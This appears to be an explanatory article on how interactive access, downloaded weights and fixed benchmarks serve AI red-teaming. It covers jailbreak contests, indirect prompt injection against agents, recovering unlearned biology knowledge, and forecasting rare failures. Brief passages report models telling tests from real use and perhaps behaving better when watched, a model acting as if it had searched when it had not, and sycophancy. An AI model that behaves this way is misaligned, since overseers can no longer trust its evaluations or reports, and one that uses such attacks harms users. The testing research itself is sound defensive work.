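# Interactive access to AI systems and its role in red-teaming and performance testing

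## Published files, running services and the claim about testing

Interactive access to an AI system is the ability to send inputs to the running system, see its outputs and choose the next input based on them. Anyone who has asked ChatGPT a question and then rephrased it has had interactive access. The alternative is static release, in which a developer publishes code, trained weights or data as files and other people must get them running themselves. Testers use both, and which tests need which form matters in practice because a law can protect one form and restrict the other, as a draft of the EU AI Act did in 2023.

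### What an AI system consists of

An AI system is built around a model, a trained program that turns an input into an output. The model's developers choose an architecture (the layout of the calculation), and training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the model does with a given input. A model stored on disk does nothing until deployment software loads the weights, passes the input in and returns the output. Commercial products add many other components, which may include a system prompt (a standing instruction that the operator places before every user's message), filters that block certain inputs or outputs, tools such as web search, and a user interface. The AI system is the model plus the deployment software and any such components. If the tools let the system carry out a chain of actions towards a goal, people call it an agent.

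Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission treats a typical agent as a system for that reason. Ordinary usage is less consistent. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found five often conflicting senses of "AI model" scattered through a single 2024 OECD document. It proposes reserving "model" for the trained parameters and architecture.

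The distinction matters to a tester because the fault can be in either the model or the application built on it. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese AlienChat case, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The court blamed the application rather than the underlying model because the application's own components had led the model to produce the material. A tester who had examined only the model might well have missed the fault.

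### Ways to reach one, and how much a tester sees

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides the ways of releasing a system into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable access and fully open. An API (application programming interface) lets a program, rather than a person at a chat window, send requests to a hosted model.

With downloaded weights, a tester can write her own system prompt or leave it out, and can retrain the model. Through an API, she can send thousands of requests from a script, but the model stays on the provider's machines. In a chat product, the company has already set the system prompt and the filters. A hosted demo is a web page, often the researchers' own, with a model running behind it. With an agent that has tools, she can also test its actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

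In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adopt a scale from software testing that describes how much of a system's internals a tester can see. Black-box access means choosing inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens everything, including the weights and gradients, and lets the tester retrain the model. Gradients show how a small change in the input would shift the output, so a program can use them to calculate an input that breaks the model instead of guessing. According to Casper and colleagues, test sets and hand-written attacks need only black-box access, whereas gradient-based attacks and retraining need much more.

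Downloaded weights are the best position on this scale for testing the model itself, but they don't show the tester the filters and system prompt that a company runs around the same model in its product. Someone with black-box access to the product tests all these parts together. As Casper and colleagues point out, she cannot study a filter separately from the rest of the system, so when a request fails she cannot be sure which part stopped it.

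### Kinds of test

A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule, both the same for every model. This makes scores comparable, but it also prevents testers from asking follow-up questions based on a model's answers.

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developers can find and fix weaknesses. Some red-teamers work through a prepared list of attacks, while adaptive attackers adjust each attempt based on the system's last response. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack produces the forbidden behaviour. Counting test cases instead of attempts can give a very different rate. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success and each test case allows 20 attempts, the rate is 5% per attempt but 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, per test case.

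Robustness is how well a system keeps its intended behaviour under unusual or hostile inputs. Red-teamers' targets include the safeguards that developers add against misuse (training the model to refuse, filters, monitoring and account rules). Real-world testing takes place outside the laboratory, with real users or on live systems. The EU AI Act defines this term more narrowly.

### The 2023 position paper

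In *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), EleutherAI and five other organisations argued that testing depends on running systems. They objected to a sentence in the Parliament's draft that excluded testing in real-world conditions from the research exemption. EleutherAI trains and publishes open language models. Its co-signatories were LAION, which releases large image-text datasets; GitHub and Hugging Face, whose platforms developers use to share code and models; Creative Commons; and Open Future. Open Future announced the paper on 26 July 2023 as input to the trilogue, the negotiation in which the EU institutions settle the final text of a law.

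They accept that developers can publish components as "static code", but argue that an interactive demo has further benefits. More people can test the system, since visitors need neither programming skill nor hardware. A demo also makes it easier to carry out broader red-teaming, automatic evaluation and ratings by crowds of volunteers. Finally, it lets people see how a model behaves in a new context. A model card, the fixed sheet of facts published with a model, can give only general information, whereas a demo lets users try the specific cases they have in mind.

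So far this is a claim about benefits, but the signatories make a stronger one in their recommendation to legislators. They write that understanding AI systems' performance, identifying their weaknesses and improving their functionality "all depend on the ability to test them in real ...", and they warn that the clause may keep researchers from making systems more robust.

The paper gives little evidence for the stronger version of the claim. It reports no experiment that compares testing with and without a demo, and its most detailed examples show the value of published files. In one, the app Lensa turned users' photographs into glamorised portraits and produced sexualised images of women. People noticed the bias by using the app, but a reporter could trace it to particular training images because LAION had published the dataset behind the underlying image model. In another, researchers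 cleared up misunderstandings about reported performance results because they had the exact models and the evaluation software. The paper also lists automatic evaluation among the things that demos support, although a script can run benchmark questions on downloaded weights just as well. Hugging Face also had an interest in the matter, since it hosted some 50,000 demos at the time.

Commentators responded to other parts of the paper. Tech Monitor quoted Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, an AI certification body, who called open source an excuse to avoid responsibility and accountability. His objection does not address the claim about testing.

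*Gradio* (Abid, Abdalla and colleagues, 2019), published four years earlier, illustrates the claim better. It presented a software package that lets people use a model through a web page, and Abid and colleagues watched one machine-learning researcher and one cardiologist use it. The two had built a classifier that judged from a single ultrasound frame whether a patient had a pacemaker. Until then, the cardiologist had delivered data in monthly batches and received accuracy figures in return, but had never used the model himself. The researcher set up the page in about ten minutes, and the cardiologist opened it through a link while the model stayed on the researcher's laboratory server.

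The cardiologist immediately began testing the model. He submitted an image that clearly showed a pacemaker, and the model found it. When he painted over the pacemaker, the prediction correctly switched to "no pacemaker". He then tried harder images and attempted to trick the model into mistakes. It was mostly correct, but flipping an image over its vertical axis often changed the prediction, and he flagged those cases for the researcher. This was one short session with one pair of people, observed by the makers of the tool, so it is not evidence of how often demos reveal faults. It does show that a demo can bring another person's expertise into testing, since the researcher could have flipped the images himself on his own copy of the model, but the demo allowed the cardiologist to take part.

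### Two contrasts in one claim

The signatories conflate two distinctions when they contrast static code with interactive systems. The first is whether the model runs on the tester's own machine, from published files, or on someone else's, as a service. The second is whether the tester settles all the questions in advance or lets each answer shape the next question, and testers do both with either kind of access.

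| | Fixed test | Interactive test |
|---|---|---|
| **Downloaded files** | A script puts benchmark questions to a local copy | A red-teamer attacks a local copy and adapts to its answers |
| **Hosted service** | A script sends the same questions through an API | A cardiologist probes a demo in his browser |

DeepSeek v3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) recommended eight Nvidia H200 processors for running the full model from its files, which in early 2025 cost at least $256,000, not including servers. Anyone with such a machine can try an attack, read the answer and improve the attack as many times as they like, without a hosted service. They can also retrain the model, which a chat window doesn't allow. Renting machines in the cloud lowers the upfront cost, and small models distilled from DeepSeek's related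 R1 (trained to imitate it) run on a personal computer.

The second route is DeepSeek's API, which then cost at most $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. At those prices, ten thousand test prompts of 500 tokens each, with answers of the same length, would have cost less than seven dollars. The third route is a chat interface, where most popular models are free for limited use and the tester writes no code. But Solaiman and colleagues note that an interface can hide further layers, such as content filters, which distort a user's picture of how the model performs.

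All three routes are interactive, but the number of people who can afford to test changes by several orders of magnitude between the first and the third. What they are testing also changes, which is easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. Of the 29 providers in the sample, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Providers differed in speed, in how much text a model could take in at once, and in how they handled errors. The researchers therefore define a hosted model by eight properties, including the model's version, the provider and the time of measurement. They did not test whether the answers were equally good. They work on AI Ping, a service that routes requests between providers and so gains from the finding that providers differ.

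*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text sampled from a commercial API with text sampled from the weights Meta had published for the same Llama model, using a statistical test of whether both sets could come from one distribution. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of deliberate distortions, where power is the chance of detecting a real difference. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights. A provider may have compressed the model to save money, or fine-tuned it, and need not have told anyone.

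This qualifies a common argument for testing the live service. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets black-box access as the minimum for any audit, arguing that it yields concrete evidence of how the audited system would behave in practice. That reasoning holds for one endpoint at one time, but not for another provider or for the same provider after a silent update. Gao and colleagues could detect the substitutions only because they had access to both the running service and the published files, which they used as a reference.

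### What the evidence has to bear on

Taken literally, the claim that testing depends on interactive access is too strong. A single weakness found with a fixed list of questions would refute it, and many have been found that way. The version worth testing is that interactive access achieves something that files and fixed tests do not, or achieves the same thing with resources that more people have. This version has three parts, which need different evidence.

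A fair comparison of how well they find weaknesses would give an adaptive tester and a fixed set of attacks the same number of attempts on the same system, then count the failures that only one of them found. If the adaptive tester clearly did better, that would support interactive testing in general. It would support hosted services in particular only where the fault was outside the model, in the filters or tools, or where the person who found it could not have run the weights herself.

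If a benchmark score predicts how well people will do with a system in their own work, trials with live users mostly add expense. Otherwise, the score measures something other than performance in use, and somebody has to watch people use the system to measure that.

Improving robustness is the hardest of the three to establish, because finding a fault does not repair it. A developer can train on every failure testers report and still end up with a system that resists only those inputs. The evidence would have to show that a system repaired using the results of interactive testing resists attacks it was not trained on better than one repaired with the same effort using a fixed set of examples.

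## Arguments from theory: what a fixed test can miss

A tester who wants to know how a large model responds to an input has to run it, because nobody can currently work out what it will do by reading its code and its billions of unlabelled weights. Researchers have traced how some networks carry out simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues regard doing this thoroughly for large models as an open challenge.

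She cannot run it on every input either. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 20 tokens, vastly more than the number of particles in the known universe. Every test is therefore a sample, and in a fixed test somebody picked the sample before seeing any answers.

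### Rare failures

Suppose a tester picks n prompts at random from those real users send and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

After 10,000 prompts with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A service with 100 million requests a day could stay within that bound and still fail 30,000 times a day. Suppose the true rate is one failure per million requests. The chance that a test of 10,000 prompts contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%, while the service would produce about 100 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million prompts with no failures.

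The need for so many prompts is a weak reason on its own to test live services, although it is often given as one. At DeepSeek's API prices of early 2025, three million prompts of 500 tokens, with answers of the same length, would have cost about $2,000, and a script can send them to a local copy just as well. Judging three million answers is harder, although a second model can do much of it. A more serious problem is that the bound holds only if the prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as real use. If a tester makes 10,000 prompts by slightly rewording 100 templates, she may learn little more than she would from 100 prompts, for which the bound is 3%.

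In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, Srivastava (2026) analyzes safety tests whose prompts differ from those in real use. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow but driven where it snows all winter. He compares a safe model with one that fails only on dangerous inputs. These inputs make up a share ε of the test and a share δ of real use, and they cause an extra loss L on a scale from 0 to 1. After m test prompts, any estimate of the risk in use has an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ for one of the two models.

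Suppose dangerous inputs make up one in 100,000 test prompts but one in ten real ones, and each causes the full loss. The true risk is then either 0 or 0.1. After 10,000 test prompts the error is still at least 0.023, and after 100,000 it is at least 0.009. Collecting a few hundred prompts from real users would help far more, since dozens of them would be dangerous.

### Repeated attempts

Someone who wants forbidden output can try again after a refusal. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which generalises the earlier calculation for 20 attempts. With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this is about 63%, so a system that refuses 99 times out of 100 offers little protection against a patient user.

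The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. If 100 attack prompts each work 1% of the time, sending each one 100 times should break the system with about 63 of them. If one prompt always works and the other 99 never do, the same number of attempts will break it with only one. The average success rate is 1% in both cases, and a test that sends each prompt once can't distinguish them.

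Repeated attempts are also not independent when a system gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, because repeating the prompt then achieves nothing. A provider may suspend an account after a few suspicious requests, which cuts the series short, while an attacker who learns from refusals is more likely to succeed on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to estimate the expected number of failures, and presents this as a first approximation that does not model correlated, adaptive or adversarial use. Correlation changes when failures happen but not their average number. A service that averages 100 failures a day might have none for a month and then 3,000 in one day, after somebody posts a working attack online.

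*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) includes an experiment with 25 rewrites of each harmful query. Small changes in wording that kept the meaning the same affected the probability of a harmful answer, so an estimate for one query is a poor guide to the model's general behaviour. Estimates over many queries, however, gave a good approximation of the risk on queries outside the sample.

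### The average and the worst case

The attack success rate on a fixed list is an average, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. If a system blocks 999 of 1,000 listed attacks, the success rate is 0.1%, but anyone who finds the remaining attack can use it repeatedly. An adaptive attacker searches for that attack, and so estimates the worst case rather than the average. As Che and colleagues emphasise, even a long search gives only a lower bound on how badly the system can behave, because worse behaviour may remain undiscovered.

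How much it helps to adapt tests along the way depends on whether earlier answers are useful for choosing later tests. Suppose a model stops following its instructions once a conversation passes a certain length, somewhere between one token and a million. A tester who chooses 20 evenly spaced lengths in advance can narrow this down to a gap of about 48,000 tokens. If she instead tests the middle of the remaining range each time, she can find the exact length in 20 tests, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

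Srivastava constructs the opposite case, a model whose triggers for bad behaviour are scattered so that no answer hints at where they lie. He proves that every question, however cleverly chosen, has the same small probability of hitting a trigger, so adaptive testing has no advantage against such a model. He leaves open whether it has an advantage against less extreme models. Ordinary language models are probably less extreme, since a partial answer or a reason for refusing can suggest how to change the next question, but only red-teaming experiments can show how much an attacker gains from this.

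Tests in which the model asks the questions provide some related evidence. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 46 puzzles, each a short and seemingly paradoxical story with a hidden explanation. No model solved any from the story alone, but the best model solved 30.4% when given up to 20 turns for yes-or-no questions and guesses. The researchers had picked puzzles that required questions, which partly explains the size of the gain. The judge who answered the questions also knew the solution, which shows how hard it is to give models the same resources in interactive and non-interactive tests.

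### Can small tests forecast large deployments?

Developers have a good reply to the argument from rare failures, which is that they may be able to predict a failure before they see one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the forbidden behaviour when it answers that query, rather than recording only whether the query failed. A query that has produced only refusals may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of eliciting the behaviour, and knowing that chance can help developers predict failures.

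Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the maximum grows as the number of queries increases. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. For each query with elicitation probability p, they compute a score, −log(−log p). If the upper tail of these scores follows a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to make the forecast.

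Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous one has an elicitation probability of 1% and the tenth most dangerous has 0.1%. In base 10, −log p is 2 for the most dangerous query and 3 for the tenth, so it shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. Extending the line gives 1.33 for 10,000 queries and 0.89 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13% for the most dangerous query. This simplified version uses two points instead of ten. If each query receives one answer, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where the product is over all the queries. This is the repeated-attempts formula with a separate probability for each query, so it doesn't wrongly assume that all attacks are equally likely to succeed.

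Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model with its refusals removed wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

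The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off, though mainly where the probabilities were tiny. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it from the model's probabilities for each word takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. The average logarithmic error was only 0.17, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the highest probability would exceed one half.

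So the method handles scale reasonably well, but it does not address a change in the kind of query. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same source, assumed that attackers do not adapt, and extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that if a model's scores on common inputs reveal little about its scores on rare ones, nobody can forecast the rare scores from common inputs alone. It proposes training models so that the tail of their risk scores becomes easier to extrapolate.

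A developer with a live product can get closer to real queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with earlier OpenAI models, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared the rates with those after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. Where the real rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts on the same categories.

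The method was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation differed from the live product's technical environment, and a smaller share arose because users' conversations had changed. The method still cannot reliably detect very rare failures, because a one-in-ten-million failure has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million conversations.

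Williams and colleagues also found that a model could distinguish transcripts of conventional tests from those of real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every conventional test as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. This is a weakness of fixed tests, because a model that can tell the difference may behave better when it is being tested. Replaying real conversations largely removes the cues that it is in a test.

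These forecasts weaken the claim that testers must interact with a live service, since the testers in both studies replayed or generated queries in bulk rather than conversing. In early trials, Williams and colleagues gained little by simulating several further turns. But their best data came from people using a hosted service, and outsiders do not have those logs. When the team instead used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts with that error are still useful to an outside tester, but WildChat exists only because its makers offered people free access to a chatbot in return for their transcripts.

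### The objection that querying is too little

Casper and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can never guarantee anything about a system, because queries can reveal a failure but cannot show that none exists. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. In their view, serious audits need access to the model's internals.

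Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor worried that a model panders to conservatives and liberals can only collect conversations and look for signs of it, unless she has access to the model's internals. With that access, she could check whether the model's internal state encodes the user's politics. If no classifier could recover the user's politics from that state, she would have much stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to them. Access to one model's weights also helps in attacking others whose weights are secret. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

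Che and colleagues tested part of this argument. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about biology. They had 65 models in all, including several snapshots from each method. They then tried to restore the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that modified the model's internal activity or weights.

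The original model scored 70% on the biology questions. After the unlearning method with the best overall result, it scored 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The strongest prompt attack raised the score to just 28%, so a tester with only a chat window would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%. Retraining took at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples. The better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a further prompt attack, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the rest of the team, on 60.

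For open models this is direct evidence of danger, since anyone can download and retrain them. Users of a hosted model cannot change its weights and may never find a prompt that recovers the knowledge, so retraining gives a cautious upper estimate of what they could recover and does not show that the service has a weakness. Even this estimate can be too low, as the five exceptions among the secret attacks show. All the unlearned models also came from one rather small model, and others may respond differently.

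Access to a model's internals also has statistical limits. A probe is a detector that reads a model's internal state. Srivastava shows that the number of samples needed to estimate risk with a probe depends on the probe's accuracy, not on how rare the triggers were in the original test. But he assumes the probe's error rates are known, and his method requires samples from real deployment. Evaluators who have never seen the dangerous behaviour would find it hard to measure how often a probe misses it.

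### What a hosted service adds to public weights

A tester who has the public weights still lacks the filters and other parts of the product, which can fail on the same prompts as the model. Suppose the model produces forbidden output once in 10,000 hostile prompts and the company's filter misses one such output in 100. If the two fail independently, the product fails once in a million prompts. But if the unusual phrasing that misleads the model also gets past the filter, the product may fail a hundred times as often. A tester can't find out which is true by testing the parts separately.

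A service also attracts real users, whose requests show what a representative sample would look like, and every bound and forecast above depends on having such a sample. But this mainly benefits the company that keeps the logs, since a tester with an ordinary account sees only her own conversations. A public demo whose operators publish the transcripts, with the users' consent, would help outside research more than a closed product with far more traffic.

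Interactive access also lets people without expensive hardware test AI systems. Additional testers help when they know things the developer does not, as the cardiologist with the pacemaker images did. If they all send similar prompts, they add little, for the same reason that rewording 100 templates adds little.

A tester using interactive access gives up control over what she is testing. If a provider replaces the model halfway through a test of 10,000 prompts that finds no failures, only 5,000 of the results apply to the new version, and the upper bound on its failure rate doubles to 0.06%. If the provider doesn't tell her about the change, she doesn't know which bound applies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of requests can leave outside testers with too few answers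 for statistically meaningful results, and that a product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities. They consider stable access to one version important for repeating other people's tests.

She also loses access to the model's internals, so she cannot do the kind of retraining that exposed the hidden biology knowledge. Providers could avoid this loss by offering what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run their own analyses on a model through an API but cannot copy its weights. They acknowledge that designing an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for auditors is an open research problem. Until providers offer such an interface, a tester with both the public weights and an account with the service can learn more than someone with only one, provided she can establish that the service runs the same model as the public weights.

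## Red-teaming experiments and public contests

In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, paid 324 American crowdworkers to get an AI assistant to say harmful things in conversation. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) analysed the resulting 38,961 attacks. The crowdworkers could read each answer before writing their next message, and their results for one safety measure contradicted those of a fixed test that Anthropic had run on it.

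### Crowdworkers against twelve models

The assistant ran on one of twelve models, and the crowdworkers did not know which. The models came in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion weights, with four versions of each. The plain version had no real safety measures. The prompted version added 14 sample conversations before the user's message, all showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The filtered version drafted 16 replies and showed only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the fourth version to give replies that the scoring model rated well. After each conversation, usually of one to four turns, the crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the scoring model rated the harmfulness of the replies.

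The crowdworkers reported succeeding about 35% of the time. They had the most trouble with the filtered version, which tended to stay harmless by being evasive. By their reports, large models were no harder to attack than small ones. By the scoring model's ratings, the trained version became harder to attack as it grew, but it had been trained to improve those ratings, so this is weak evidence of greater safety.

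The result for the prompted version was surprising because Anthropic had earlier found, using a public set of fixed text openings, that the sample conversations made the model less toxic, especially at the largest size. Against live testers, they made no discernible difference. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed openings may have been less hostile than the testers' conversations. If so, a more hostile fixed list might have exposed the weakness too. The fixed test overstated the benefit of the sample conversations, but the experiment can't show how much of the discrepancy came from the testers' ability to adapt.

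Even thousands of live attacks do not guarantee good coverage. About 50 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's dataset, and nobody tried to get harmful code out of the models, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that is missing from the dataset.

### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2023, DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosted a public red-teaming event. According to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, on a platform from the data company Scale AI. In a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called the event the first public assessment of its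 kind.

Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks and competed for a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The totals average about 74 messages per person, or three or four per task for someone who tried them all. Contestants therefore had little time to learn from a model's answers.

The organisers published their findings in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) summarises the themes as information integrity, privacy and societal harm. The tasks ranged from political misinformation and demographic bias to claims of sentience. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* notes that the organisers did not claim to settle how common such problems are. The participants' messages could hardly have settled this, because the participants were trying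 to cause the problems.

The goal of a follow-up contest was to discover major flaws in a language model, as one winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The contest went beyond single jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. This is a better use of a crowd, since a developer learns little about what to repair from one jailbreak among 165,000 messages.

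### Professional testers and automated attacks

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, came closer to a direct comparison. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services. They tested four defended versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Experienced testers had 30 minutes per request in a chat window, and up to three could try the same request, each starting from scratch. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked every claimed success. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single message.

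On the three defences that people and automated attacks tested in the same set-up, people succeeded on between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points more of the requests than all six automated attacks combined. The fourth defence was Cygnet, a closed model from the security company Gray Swan AI. People succeeded on 70.4% of the requests, whereas Cygnet's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks in their own set-up. Cygnet had looked more robust than one of the open defences under automated attack, but people found it easier to break. If that reversal is real, a buyer who chose between the two by their benchmark scores would have picked the one more vulnerable to human attackers.

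Li and colleagues also attacked a model that had undergone unlearning. Human testers spent 240 hours in total and did 25.6 points better than the combined automated attacks on 43 biology questions. They had no technical background in biosecurity and found the task harder than HarmBench. By contrast, Che and colleagues' prompt attacks recovered almost nothing from their best unlearned model. The two teams used different measures, but a failed prompt attack is weaker evidence of successful unlearning if nobody has tried a long conversation with the model.

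The experiment does not isolate the contribution of human testers. More than 91% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, while the automated attacks were limited to one. Some of those attacks do adapt by refining a prompt over many tries, but not through conversation. Human testing also cost orders of magnitude more. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better. The results do show that defences with single-digit failure rates on a standard suite can fail on most of the same requests when the attacker can reply.

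### Contests against agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a much larger contest, which Gray Swan ran for a month in spring 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. The models acted as agents in 44 invented settings. In one, the model played a medical clerk that could look up patients' records but was told not to reveal them to other patients. The tools were simulated, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges ruled on each claimed success, and experts from the institute heard appeals.

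Participants broke the agents' rules more than 62,000 times. The success rate was 3.4% when measured by attempt, 12.7% by user session and 100% by forbidden behaviour, because participants eventually produced every such behaviour in every model. Zou and colleagues used the session rate to compare models. The 22 models and 44 settings gave at most 968 combinations, with an average of about 64 successes each, so most successes repeated a failure that somebody had already found.

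In the contest, attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% when participants placed hostile instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a log file. A tester with only a bare model would have to build the tools and documents herself to find this more serious weakness, but she could do so, since the contest's own tools were only simulations.

Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them as a fixed test on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and after ten queries the rate was close to 100% for most models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest. A fixed list can therefore be a very severe test if people have recently built it by interacting with similar systems. Zou and colleagues plan to keep the list private and refresh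 it through new contests, because developers could otherwise prepare for it.

A later contest focused on attacks hidden in the content an agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it caused the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust. The two contests used different models and denominators, and the later one had a stricter criterion, so the drop from 27.1% the year before to 3.2% does not show how much safer agents became.

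Participants in the later contest could also see the whole conversation between user and agent. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page usually can't watch the agent read it. Interactive access therefore made these testers stronger than many real attackers, which helps find weaknesses but makes a first attempt look more dangerous than it is.

### A bounty on one set of safeguards

Anthropic instead had many people attack one system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that check what a user sends and what the model writes, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the safeguards on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers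 to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded their results against answers from a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When the graders required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the red-teaming took 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

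The 3/n bound for prompts also applies to hours. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate, finding none in 4,720 hours puts that rate below about one per 1,600 hours, with 95% confidence. A thousand people spending an evening each could exceed 4,720 hours. The rate is probably not constant, because attackers learn and share what they learn.

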